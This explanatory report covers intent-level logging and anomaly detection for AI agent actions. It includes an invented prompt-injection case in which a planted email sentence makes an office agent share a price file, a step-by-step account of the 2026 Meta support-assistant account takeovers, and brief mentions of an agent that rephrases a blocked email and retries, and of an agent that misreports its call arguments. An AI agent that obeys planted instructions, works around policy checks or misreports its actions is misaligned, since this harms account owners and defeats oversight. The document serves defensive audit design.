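# Intent-Level Logging and Anomaly Detection for AI Agent Actions

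## What ordinary logs record about an AI agent, and what they leave out

Intent-level logging means recording, alongside each action an AI agent takes, who requested it, its purpose, the authority for it and the stated reason. Anomaly detection means searching those records for actions that do not fit. Both matter because agents now change records, send messages and call services for other people in ordinary business systems, whose logs date from a time when only people and fixed programs did these things.

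An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses much the same definition and emphasizes the loop in which the model picks an action, receives the result and decides what to do next. A tool call is one request by an agent to an outside function, such as a database query or an email change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly, so that a harmless lookup counts as much as a payment. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. An agent's trajectory is the ordered sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run.

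### Application logs, audit logs and traces

In an application log, ordinary software records the time, caller, operation and result of each of its events. Programmers use it mostly to find faults. A security audit log has a narrower use, which is to help an investigator establish afterwards who did what. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute, requires audit records to establish six things: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, processes or objects involved. It does not require them to record the purpose of an action or the reason for it, though an organisation may add fields for these.

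Application logs and audit logs typically list events one at a time, while a trace links them. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation from start to finish. The span for a whole run contains the spans for each model call and tool call, and all of them carry the same trace identifier. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) shows how a program can build such a trace without changes to the agent's own code. The program wraps each of the agent's public methods in a small function that logs a "start" event, runs the method, and then logs either a "complete" event, with the duration and a summary of the result, or an error event. Other hooks capture calls to databases and web services. If the model's reply contains a marked-off passage of reasoning, the program extracts it and logs it as a separate event; otherwise, it logs no reasoning for that reply. The paper describes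 a design and gives no measurements to support its claims of low overhead and better risk analysis.

A well-built trace shows the order of an agent's actions and how they are connected, but it can still omit their purpose. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the draft naming rules of a widely used open-source tracing project, provides fields for the agent's name and identifier, the conversation, the model, the number of tokens used and the type of any error. The closest it comes to recording a purpose is a free-text description of the agent, such as "Helps with math problems", which covers the agent's general function rather than its current task. The agent spans have no field for the authority behind an action. Recording user messages and system instructions is opt-in, so a trace made with the default settings omits the user's request. The conventions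 warn that these messages and instructions may contain sensitive information.

Some vendors sell the two kinds of record side by side. According to Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, CloudTrail captures an agent's calls to the cloud interface, and a separate service, AgentCore Observability, captures its reasoning chains, tool calls and what AWS calls "decision artifacts".

### One call, three histories

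An invented example shows why the missing fields matter more for agents than for other software. An office manager has an agent with access to her mailbox and her files. The company lets the agent share files with outside partners when she asks for it. One afternoon the file service writes this line to its application log:

```
14:02:11  caller=office-agent  op=share_file  file=supplier-prices
          recipient="Dana Reyes, Northfield"  result=OK
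```

Suppose first that the caller was a fixed program, such as a file-sharing website. Only one path through the code leads to that operation, in which a signed-in person opens the file, picks a recipient and presses a button. Anyone who can read the code therefore knows what happened before the log line was written. The line doesn't record the person's motive, but that hardly matters, because she chose the file and recipient herself and an investigator can ask her why. There are exceptions, such as when an attacker tricks a browser into sending a request that its user never made, but security engineers have specific defences against them. Ordinarily, the application log is enough.

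With an agent, the code establishes only that the model chose the call. At least three histories fit the line.

- The manager wrote "Send Dana at Northfield the supplier prices". Northfield is a consultancy that her company has hired, and the call does what she wanted.
- She wrote "Send Dana the supplier prices" and meant Dana Cole in accounts. The agent found the wrong Dana in her contacts.
- She wrote "Summarise my unread mail". One of the unread messages contained a sentence, addressed to any AI assistant that might read it, with the instruction to share the price file with Dana Reyes. The agent treated the sentence as part of its job.

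Each time, the credential was valid, the operation was permitted and the result was OK. Surapani and colleagues trace the difficulty to a separation of roles. The person who requests the task, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be distinct, and planning steps, retrieved documents and earlier tool results can lie between the request and the action. They propose keeping two graphs separate. The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the provenance graph shows where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. In the mailbox run, the delegation graph shows nothing wrong, because the manager did give the agent access to her files. The fault appears only in the provenance graph, which links the content that prompted the call to a stranger's email.

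So a reviewer needs the manager's request, the text that the agent read, and a record linking both to the call. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) includes prompts, reasoning, outputs and external material given to the model, such as the content of web pages, in an agent's activity log. Even these records may not be enough in the case of the two Danas, because the call appears to match the request. The reviewer would also have to know that the manager's contacts include a second Dana and that the manager more likely meant her.

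### Four things called intent

Writers on agents use "intent" for at least four different things, and they differ in who produces them. For the run with the planted instruction they would look like this:

| Sense | Who produces it | Content in the mailbox run |
|---|---|---|
| Requested purpose | The person who gives the agent its task | "Summarise my unread mail" |
| Authorised purpose | The organisation that runs the agent, or the owner of the resource | The agent may share files with outside partners when the manager asks |
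| Stated reason | The agent itself, before or after it acts | "Dana needs the current prices for her review" |
| Inferred purpose | An analyst or another model that reads the record afterwards | "The agent obeyed a text in the mailbox and gave away the price list" |

The requested purpose is good evidence of what the manager typed, if the log takes her words from her own channel and not from the agent's summary. It is weaker evidence of what she wanted. *Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026), a research post from Microsoft, says that user intent is typically inferred from the request and its context. Its example is the query "Weather now", where the agent has to supply the place. The mix-up over Dana comes from the same difference between what the manager typed and what she wanted. A requester can also lie, or ask for something they have no right to request.

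An advantage of the authorised purpose is that people write it down before the run. If they keep it out of the agent's reach, neither the agent nor planted text can change it. Copty and colleagues divide it into three layers: the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the limits its developer designed. They rank all three above the user's wishes, so an agent built to sort mail should not delete messages on its own, even at the user's request, unless it has explicit authorisation. Surapani and colleagues instead treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority, and everything downstream must stay within what that person delegated. The two orderings can coexist, but a reviewer must then check both whether the organisation allows this kind of action and whether the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, wanted this particular one.

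The authorised purpose is limited as evidence because it is general. A policy that permits sharing "when the manager asks" doesn't help a reviewer who cannot find out whether she asked. Reviewers therefore also need authority evidence, which is recorded proof that the principal may have this action done to this resource, such as a confirmation from an account's registered address. Without it, a reviewer cannot tell an owner from someone who claims to be the owner. That difference mattered when Instagram's support assistant changed the email addresses on other people's accounts.

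The stated reason is the most tempting of the four, because the agent can supply one for every call. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that the reasoning chain is especially important because intent and safety-relevant behaviour often appear there before any outside action reflects them. This applies to benchmark runs, though it probably carries over to some extent. But the agent writes its reason from the same context that shaped its action. A model that has mistaken a planted sentence for an instruction will quite likely produce a reason that sounds like normal office business. NIST suggests that organisations consider leaving out extra audit fields that could mislead, and an agent's explanation of itself is an obvious candidate. The stated reason seems most useful as a check against the request, where a reviewer learns something if it conflicts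 with the requested purpose but rather little if the two agree.

The inferred purpose is the least direct evidence of what happened. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes Watson, a system that reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's observable inputs and outputs. According to the survey, this reasoning was never part of the agent's output, and the same evidence may yield different labels or reconstructions. An inferred purpose is therefore a hypothesis, and the log should name the person or model that made it. If the log stores it in the same field as the stated reason, later readers can't tell whether the agent gave that reason or it was inferred.

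### Whether a standard defines the term

None of the standards and drafts closest to the subject defines "intent-level" logging. NIST's audit controls and OpenTelemetry's agent spans don't include the idea at all. Two Internet-Drafts, which are proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and have no force as standards, partly address it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the class of action, the outcome and a trust level; its abstract does not list purpose as a mandatory field. The broader *Agent Auditing Architecture* (IETF, 2026) aims to let an auditor reconstruct the full chain from user intent to execution, including delegations and authorisation decisions. The trade publisher NHIMG notes in its glossary entry for a related term, "agent intent tracing", that definitions vary across vendors and no single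 standard governs the practice. A trade glossary is weak evidence, but its remark is consistent with the documents above.

"Intent-level trace" is therefore a working label for a record that links each action in an agent's run to the request, purpose, authority and stated reason behind it. Wang and colleagues found that agent logs commonly keep inputs, outputs, timings and execution context, while fewer approaches record reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. They attribute this difference to effort, because software can capture operational detail directly at run time, but someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning or attach the permission to the action.

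### Three kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is a departure from past behaviour, an explicit rule or the assigned task, and is not necessarily harmful. Detecting each kind requires recording different information.

An anomaly detector compares each run with a baseline, a model of normal behaviour usually learned from earlier runs. If the office agent has never shared a file with Northfield, the call stands out whether or not the manager asked for it. But if the agent shares files with Northfield every week, the call produced by the planted instruction looks normal.

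Detecting rule violations requires no history of the agent's behavior. The company might forbid the agent to share price files with outsiders unless the manager confirms, and a short program can check each call against that rule. The program will also block honest requests until the manager confirms them, and it will miss anything the rule's author did not anticipate. Wang and colleagues describe a related method that looks for fixed patterns within a single run, such as repeated calls with nearly identical content, a sign that the agent is stuck in a loop.

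A detector can recognise a departure from the task only if it has access to the task. "Summarise my unread mail" doesn't call for sharing a file, so a file share prompted by the planted instruction stands out even when the recipient is familiar and no rule forbids the call. This comparison requires judgement about meaning, so it needs a person or an auditor, a language model that reads part of a trajectory and judges whether an action is acceptable. Because such reading takes considerable time or compute, a lighter first check, or gate, can decide which actions receive it. The misread request may well pass all three kinds of check if Dana Reyes is a regular recipient and the manager confirms without looking closely.

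Three figures describe how well such a detector works. For example, a detector might check 100 runs, of which 10 are harmful, and flag 8 of the harmful runs and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of harmful runs flagged, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs flagged, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful, is 8 out of 17, or about 47%. Precision falls steeply as harmful runs become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

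## The support assistant that changed other people's account emails

Meta's AI support assistant was an agent that could act on people's accounts. When Meta (2026) launched it across Facebook and Instagram in March, the company promised that it would resolve account problems from start to finish, typically with a first reply in under five seconds. Meta said the assistant could, among other things, reset passwords and update profile settings. Meta had also begun to offer it to people who could not log in, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. Those people are the hardest for any support service to help, because they can't prove they own an account by signing in to it.

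By the end of May 2026, people were asking the assistant to attach their own email addresses to other people's accounts, and then resetting the passwords.

### The takeovers

The abuse began well before it became public. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Telegram users may have known of the weakness since March, according to a 404 Media report cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*.

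On 31 May, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported the next day, word spread through several Telegram channels that the assistant would add an email address to an existing account as part of a password reset. Pro-Iranian hackers posted a video of the method. Press accounts of the video and of similar screenshots agree on the main steps:

1. The attacker used a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, to seem to be near the owner's home town.
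2. The attacker asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker typed a request. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes one that begins "Just link my new email address. This is my username", and goes on to give the new address and promise to send the code.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address.
5. The attacker copied the code into the chat, and the assistant displayed a button for resetting the password.

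TechCrunch verified that the mailbox shown in the video had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*. Without that check, the video would be weak evidence because the hackers made it themselves.

That weekend, hackers posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the Obama White House's dormant account and on the account of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Other hackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. Security researcher Jane Wong found that someone had changed her password. She got back into her account within minutes, according to a Reuters report cited in TechRound's *Hackers Tricked Instagram’s AI To Leak Your Log In Details*.

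On Monday 1 June, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had fixed the problem. More users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

The official count is 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It covers people whose password someone reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone), and whose account an outsider had probably entered. The count probably overstates the number of accounts stolen. The Nebraska copy of Meta's letter to state attorneys general, *Incident Notification* (2026), describes that state's figure of 37 users as an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the real owners.

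A larger number comes from internal Meta documents. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the attacks affected about 34,000 accounts, that hackers breached 20,000 of these and that more than 3,500 lost their usernames. Isaac and Tan don't explain the difference, but the remaining 14,000 or so may be accounts where a reset went through and two-factor authentication stopped the login.

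### Where the accounts conflict

Early reporters relied on the hackers' videos and the victims' posts. Meta could inspect its own systems, but it was writing to regulators about its failure and had an interest in describing the fault narrowly. Some of the disagreements between them affect what a log could have shown.

The reports conflict most clearly over whether two-factor authentication stopped the attackers. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, they bypassed it entirely. Meta says in its letter that they could log in only where the owner had not switched it on. On balance the evidence favours Meta. The hackers who released the video gave the same account as Meta, and they had no obvious reason to understate what their method could do. The reports can be reconciled if, as Engadget suggests, attackers could request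 a reset on a protected account but could not then take it over. However, Android Authority reported that Wong told followers she had lost a second account despite two-factor authentication, after Meta had announced its fix. This doesn't fit Meta's account, but someone may have used another method.

The claim that attackers faked selfies has weaker support. The Decoder attributes it to a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, which said that attackers who met an identity check ran the victim's public photos through an AI video generator and submitted the resulting clip. Such a check did exist, since Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) had announced an optional selfie video for account recovery. But Meta's letter does not mention selfies, and MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) described takeovers with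 no verification check. Attackers may have met a check on some accounts but not on others.

Meta and the press also describe the action differently. In most press reports, the assistant added the attacker's address to the account or replaced the old one. According to Meta's letter, the attacker asked for a reset link and gave an address unconnected to the account, and the system sent the link there when it should have refused. The letter does not say that the address on file ever changed. If it didn't, an investigator who searched the logs for changed email addresses would have missed the attack, because the harmful event was an outgoing message.

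Meta writes that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path" that failed to compare the supplied address with the registered one. Stone likewise told The New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not at fault. The Next Web blames the chatbot for complying without establishing who was asking. These explanations overlap, since the assistant passed on a stranger's request and the software behind it carried it out without comparing the addresses. If Meta is right that the agent worked as intended, a monitor that looked only for malfunctions in the agent would have missed the incident.

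Several smaller discrepancies remain. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. Meta told the attorneys general that it had disabled the support tool, but internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan record a decision to leave all products on and pause one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat". That experiment may be the same tool under another name. Meta confirms that someone hacked the Obama White House account but disputes that they used this method.

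### Two records of one takeover

The table below compares an application log with an intent-level trace for a single takeover. Both are illustrations based on the press version of events, in which the email address changes. None of the entries comes from Meta's systems.

| Field | Application log | Intent-level trace |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 May, 21:14:07 | 30 May, 21:14:07 |
| Caller | support-assistant, authorised | support-assistant, authorised |
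| Operation | Update email | Update email |
| Target account | @shortname | @shortname |
| Result | Success | Success |
| Requester | Not recorded | Person in support chat, not signed in, apparently near the owner's usual city |
| Account owner | Not recorded | Holder of the registered email address |
| Requested purpose | Not recorded | "Link my new email address" |
| Authorised purpose | Not recorded | Help owners regain access to their own accounts |
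| Authority evidence | Not recorded | **None.** The requester returned a code sent to the new address; the registered address received no message |
| Stated reason | Not recorded | "The user has lost access to their old email and needs a new one to log in" |

A reviewer who saw only the application log would have no reason to question this line, because it would look the same if the account's real owner had asked for the change.

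Most of the extra fields in the trace don't show whether the request was legitimate either. The requested purpose is exactly what an owner with a new mailbox would type. The location looks right because the attacker chose it. The stated reason is worse than unhelpful, because it gives an innocent explanation that nobody has checked. The assistant would have written it from the conversation, which contained only the attacker's version of events, so it need not have been deceptive or careless. A person or an auditor model comparing the reason with the request would find them consistent, and might well treat that as reassuring.

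A reviewer can still use the authority evidence, which doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives. The authorised purpose covers owners and their own accounts, and nothing in the record connects the person in the chat to the owner of @shortname.

The gap is easy to overlook because the attacker returned the correct one-time code, and a log field called "verified" might have contained "yes". But the code showed only that the attacker could read mail at the new address, which the attacker had just supplied. To be useful, the field has to record what the evidence proves and about whom.

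An empty field shows that the assistant should not have made the change yet, and a reviewer can act on that while the requester's identity is still in doubt. The requester may be a thief, or an owner who has lost access to a mailbox and has no evidence to offer. The second possibility is consistent with Meta's caveat that some of the logins may have been legitimate.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has long called this kind of failure a confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a privileged program to use privileges they lack. The Decoder, again drawing on The CyberSec Guru, calls the Instagram case a textbook example. An ordinary user could not directly change an account's email address or reset its password without logging in, but the assistant could. The attacker asked the assistant, which made the request to Instagram with its own authority. A check of only the caller's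 identity would have found a trusted support tool.

The remedy for a confused deputy is to base the decision on the authority of the person behind the request. This is difficult when an agent uses one powerful credential for everyone, because the service it calls receives the same credential whether the account's owner or an impostor is in the chat. Surapani and colleagues propose a delegation graph that shows who passed authority to whom. It would have exposed the problem, because it would have had no link from the account's owner to the person instructing the assistant.

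Commentators disagreed about whether this was also a prompt injection, an attack in which text fed to a model makes it depart from its instructions. The Decoder says it was, because a language model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, thought it hardly qualified and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a one-step account takeover. His reading fits the quoted request better. The attacker didn't hide anything in a document or try to talk the assistant out of its rules. The attacker asked for a service the assistant offered, in words an honest customer might use, so a filter trained to spot manipulative text would have found little to flag. Comparing the action with the request would not have revealed the attack either, because the two matched.

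The failure does not depend on a language model either. The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can trick human support staff in much the same way. A human agent might at least have noticed something odd after the tenth such request, while the assistant could quickly repeat the mistake thousands of times.

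### Whether a check in the tool would have been enough

A working check would have prevented the takeovers, if the fault was the one Meta describes. Meta says that before it relaunches the tool, it will make the system verify the supplied email address against the account's existing information before any reset begins. Ordinary code makes that comparison, so nothing written in the chat can override it. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original address or to a device the owner has already verified, which would also have worked. Either is better than an alert after a takeover. The Decoder reports that short usernames changed hands within minutes, so a reviewer who opened the case an hour later would have been too late to stop the sale.

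Prevention should therefore come first, but this case shows that it isn't enough on its own. Meta's letter describes a system that "did not properly verify" the address, which suggests that the company meant to have this check. The check failed in one path through the code, and according to the Maine listing, the breach was discovered 44 days after it began. A separate record could have revealed the failure much earlier. If the check works, no reset links should go to addresses that aren't on file, and a short program can count any that do. Meta's engineers would have known from a single such link that something was broken, whatever the requester's intentions.

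Looking for unusual account behaviour is a poorer substitute. In its March announcement, Meta described an AI system that had stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, which each looked harmless alone. Meta presented this as an early test result and did not say that the system monitored Instagram's recovery chats. Even if the system had monitored them, the VPN would have disguised the new location, and every successful recovery involves a password change.

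The check that Meta promises would make recovery harder for owners who no longer control their registered address. Some have lost access to an old mailbox. Others were hacked earlier by a thief who replaced the address on file, so a strict comparison would send the reset link to the thief. To help these owners, a recovery service has to accept other evidence. Meta's 2025 announcement mentions familiar devices, familiar locations and the selfie video. Attackers reportedly imitated two of the three. If the selfie reports are accurate, the traces of some takeovers would have contained false authority evidence, and a rule that looked only for an empty field would have let them through.

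## Deciding what to record

An investigator can use only the fields that someone decided to record before anything went wrong. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that if a field is missing from every log entry and left no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can recover it. To spot the Instagram takeovers in a log, Meta's engineers would have needed to see the address that received the reset link next to the one on file.

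### Eleven fields

The table below shows a completed record for the invented mailbox run, in which an office agent was summarising its user's mail when a planted sentence led it to share a price file.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the file share |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Who asked for the work? | The office manager, signed in with her company account |
| Agent identity | Which agent acted, and in which version? | office-agent, with its model and prompt versions |
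| Delegation chain | Through whom did the authority pass? | Company, then manager, then office-agent |
| Task | What did the requester ask for? | "Summarise my unread mail" |
| Source of each instruction | Where did the text behind the call come from? | An unread message from an outside sender |
| Target resource and owner | What does the call affect, and whose is it? | supplier-prices, owned by the purchasing team |
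| Authority evidence | What proves that the principal may have this done? | None: no request from the manager to share a file |
| Arguments | What exactly did the agent send? | Recipient Dana Reyes, Northfield; permission to view |
| Result | What changed? | Reyes can now open the file |
| Stated reason | What explanation did the agent give? | "Dana needs the current prices for her review" |
| Policy decision | Which rule allowed the call, and what did it test? | Allowed by the partner-sharing rule, which tested only whether Northfield is a partner |

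The original application log recorded the caller, the file, the recipient and the result. A reviewer needs the other rows to see that nobody with authority had requested the share, and that the rule that should have caught this never checked for it.

The requester's name is of little use unless the log entry also records how the system established it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorisation, which determines whether that person may request a given action. A company login is fairly good evidence of identity, but a username typed into a support chat is almost no evidence at all.

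A record also needs more than the agent's name, because the agent's behaviour can change when a developer edits its prompt or replaces its model. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a schema, the Agent Execution Record, that lists the versions of the agent, its model and its prompt separately. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed reference architecture, requires the exact versions of policies and plans as well. An investigator can use these versions to check whether odd behaviour began on the day of an update.

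The delegation chain matters most when no person typed a request, because without it an investigator would have no one to ask about the run. In Vispute and Kadam's running example, an agent diagnoses database failures without supervision. The chain begins with an automatic incident trigger, passes through the on-call payments team and ends with the agent, which has permission only to read that team's monitoring data.

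Chains get longer when agents delegate to other agents. Nian and colleagues describe a case where agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. If the log records only B's call, the auditor can see who carried out the action but not who started it. Surapani and colleagues add that delegation can branch and merge, and that in a well-formed system each link passes on no more authority than it received. A program can check this link by link if the log records the permitted scope at each one.

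### The task and the source of each instruction

The task field should hold the requester's own words, including later messages that change the request, and an identifier that every later call repeats. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* includes a sample record of this kind, with an intent identifier alongside the trace and span identifiers.

An agent usually makes a plan between receiving a request and calling a tool, and that plan can change. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an annotated log entry for a single tool call, a coding agent's call to read a configuration file. The entry records which step of the plan the call served and how many times the agent has changed the plan since the user approved it, which in this example is zero. A higher count doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, but a reviewer would want to check that the new plan still serves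 the request.

Chen and colleagues' entry also labels the origin of the data. The call's input is labeled "user-intent:trusted", the output's label confines it to the user's workspace, and another field names the next step that received the output. In the mailbox run, an "outside sender" label on the input would have pointed the reviewer to the planted message.

Such labels can show which texts the model had read before the call, but not which one prompted it. If the manager had forty unread messages, any of them could have prompted the call. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends storing causal dependencies separately from clock order, which is sensible because the last message before a call may not be the one that led to it. But someone still has to work out those dependencies, which is hard to do for a language model's calls.

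### The resource, the right to touch it, and the rule applied

The owner of the target resource should have a separate field because the owner's consent may be the one that counts. Neither Chen and colleagues' entry nor Surapani and colleagues' notation for a tool call has one. The omission is serious for a support assistant that edits strangers' accounts, but it hardly matters for a coding agent that reads files in its user's own workspace.

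A valid permission is not enough evidence of authority. The entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* records that the call fell within the scope of a capability token and that the token had 2,847 seconds left. A capability token is a short-lived credential that restricts an agent to certain operations on certain resources, so the entry shows only that the agent may use the tool. In the Instagram takeovers, such a token would have been valid every time, because Meta had given the assistant the power to reset passwords. The authority field has to connect the principal to the particular account.

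The policy decision shows how the system applied its own rules. Chen and colleagues store the name and version of the policy, the outcome, and a fingerprint of the facts behind it. The version matters because the organisation may have rewritten the policy by the time anyone investigates.

Refusals belong in the record too. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email can't tell whether the agent followed the rule throughout or found a way around it.

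### Arguments, results and stated reasons

Logging software should copy the arguments from the call itself, not from the agent's account of it. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its call specified Ashburn. The log should also record what changed, because "success" means only that the service accepted the request. For a change of email address, the useful entry is the old address and the new one.

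The Agent Execution Record divides the agent's explanation of each step into three fields. Intent is why the agent chose the action, observation is what it concluded from the result, and inference is how that conclusion changed its plan. In the database example, the agent checks whether each machine is accepting connections and finds that one is not. Its observation is that this explains the reported failures, and its inference is that it should drop the original plan and examine that machine. The agent reports all three fields itself, and its report may be wrong.

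### How the published schemas compare

The schemas differ partly because they serve different purposes. AlSayyad and colleagues designed AgentTrace to show developers and security staff what an agent is doing, and it sorts events into three surfaces. The operational surface covers the agent's method calls, the cognitive surface its exchanges with the language model, and the contextual surface its interactions with databases, web services and other outside systems. Vispute and Kadam want to compare an agent's reasoning over hundreds of runs. Surapani and colleagues' notation lists what an authorisation check should consider when an agent calls a tool, and Chen and colleagues' audit entry illustrates a security design.

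| | AgentTrace | Agent Execution Record | Authorisation notation | Audit entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester and agent | Agent name | Trigger; versions of agent, model and prompt | Ordered chain of principals | User, model and platform version |
| Authority | No field | Delegating team, mechanism, permissions and chain | Delegated scope | Capability token, its scope and time left |
| Task | Inside the logged prompt | Ticket summary and versioned plans | Session context | Plan step; fingerprint of the request |
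| Arguments and results | Summaries | Inputs and outputs of each call | Operation, target and arguments | Arguments; fingerprint and size of the output |
| Stated reason | Excerpts of thoughts, plans and reflections | Intent, observation and inference | None | Description of the plan step |
| Source of instructions | Provenance of outside data | Documents the agent retrieved | Provenance evidence | Trust labels on inputs and outputs |

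AgentTrace would have recorded an Instagram takeover in detail, but nothing about the requester's right to the account. The Agent Execution Record comes closest to covering the eleven fields because it includes both authority and reasons. Combined with the policy decision and the trust labels from the audit entry, it would cover nearly all of them. An organisation would still have to add the resource's owner and the evidence linking the principal to that resource.

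OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover the operational part but, as the opening section explained, have no field for authority. Vispute and Kadam, who are promoting a rival schema, say the conventions were not designed to record authority or structured reasoning. The published fields support their claim about authority. The two schemas can be used together, since software that writes an Agent Execution Record can also emit OpenTelemetry spans. A simple way to link them, suggested by the sample record in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, is for the operator to keep timings and errors in the ordinary trace, store purpose and authority in a second record, and give both the same trace identifier.

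There is little evidence yet that any of these layouts helps a reviewer catch more problems. Chen and colleagues warn that their examples are illustrative and not ready for deployment. Vispute and Kadam report a preliminary deployment on one agent, with wider validation still under way.

A logging design can also aim to record intent but lack the fields to do so. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes an "action audit trail" that should capture why an agent acted and link each action to the request that triggered it. The sample code stores only the time, the session, the action's name and phase, and any error details, so a developer who copied it would have an ordinary application log.

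### What existing loggers keep

Wang and colleagues found that agent logs commonly include operational detail but less often include reasoning and permissions. They based this finding on a comparison of 16 logging approaches, not on all 90 studies in their survey.

Under their definitions, a saved prompt or reply does not count as reasoning unless the log also contains an explicit plan or rationale. An agent's name does not count as permission information unless the log also holds the permission that decides whether the action is allowed, so the line "caller=office-agent" would fail. One of the systems that pass attaches the delegation and the authorisation to each action at a shared gateway between the agents and outside tools.

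Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness where one agent hands work to another. Many systems log what happens inside each agent, but fewer preserve the connection between agents. Without it, even complete logs of both agents don't show that one was working for the other. Nian and colleagues reviewed a different group of works against their own framework and also judged that observability tools don't address responsibility.

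Sixteen approaches is a small sample, and it comes from research. The survey excluded industrial documentation that lacked enough technical and empirical detail, so commercial products may do better or worse.

An organisation that can't add everything at once should probably start recording the authority for each action before the agent's reasoning. An analyst can infer a possible reason later from the surrounding messages, but can't infer that an account's owner confirmed a request if no one kept the confirmation.

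### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how much of an agent's activity survives in the record. Both begin with the policy-relevant actions in a run, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, which the organisation has to define for itself. Call this set *S*<sub>rel</sub>, and let *S*<sub>cov</sub> be the actions in it for which the record preserves at least one field. The Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear at all:

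$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|S_{\mathrm{cov}}|}{|S_{\mathrm{rel}}|}$$

Record Fidelity (RF) measures how well the record describes those that do appear. For each action *s*, *F*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*) is the smallest set of fields from which an auditor could reconstruct the action's outside effect, and *F̂*(*s*) is the set of fields that the record preserves. RF is the average share of needed fields that survive:

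$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\mathrm{cov}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\mathrm{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) \cap \hat{F}(s)|}{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)|}$$

Suppose that a support assistant takes four relevant actions during an account takeover. These figures are invented.

| Action | Fields needed | Needed fields recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Send a code to the new address | 4 | 0 | Not in the record |
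| Check the code | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Change the registered address | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |

Three of the four actions appear, so ACR is 3/4, or 75%. RF is the average of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, or about 67%. RF excludes the missing action because that action already lowers ACR.

An organisation needs both numbers, because a log that lists every call by name and nothing else has perfect coverage but almost no fidelity, while one that fully describes a tenth of the calls has high fidelity but low coverage. Nian and colleagues also define values for cases where a formula would divide by zero. If a run contains no relevant actions, both measures are 1, because there was nothing to miss. If it contains some and the record has none of them, RF is 0.

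Both figures can mislead because they count every action equally, so routine work can hide a serious gap. If the assistant in the example had made twenty further lookups, all fully recorded, ACR would be 23/24 and RF would be 22/23, both about 96%, even though the address change would be as poorly documented as before. It would be better to calculate the measures separately for the actions that can do damage.

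The scores also depend on which fields the organisation lists as necessary. Nian and colleagues count caller identity and approval context among the fields whose loss ruins fidelity. An organisation that required only operation, target, arguments and result could score 100% on a record with no evidence of authority. ACR also needs an independent count of actions, for instance from the tools themselves, because a log can't show how many actions are missing from it.

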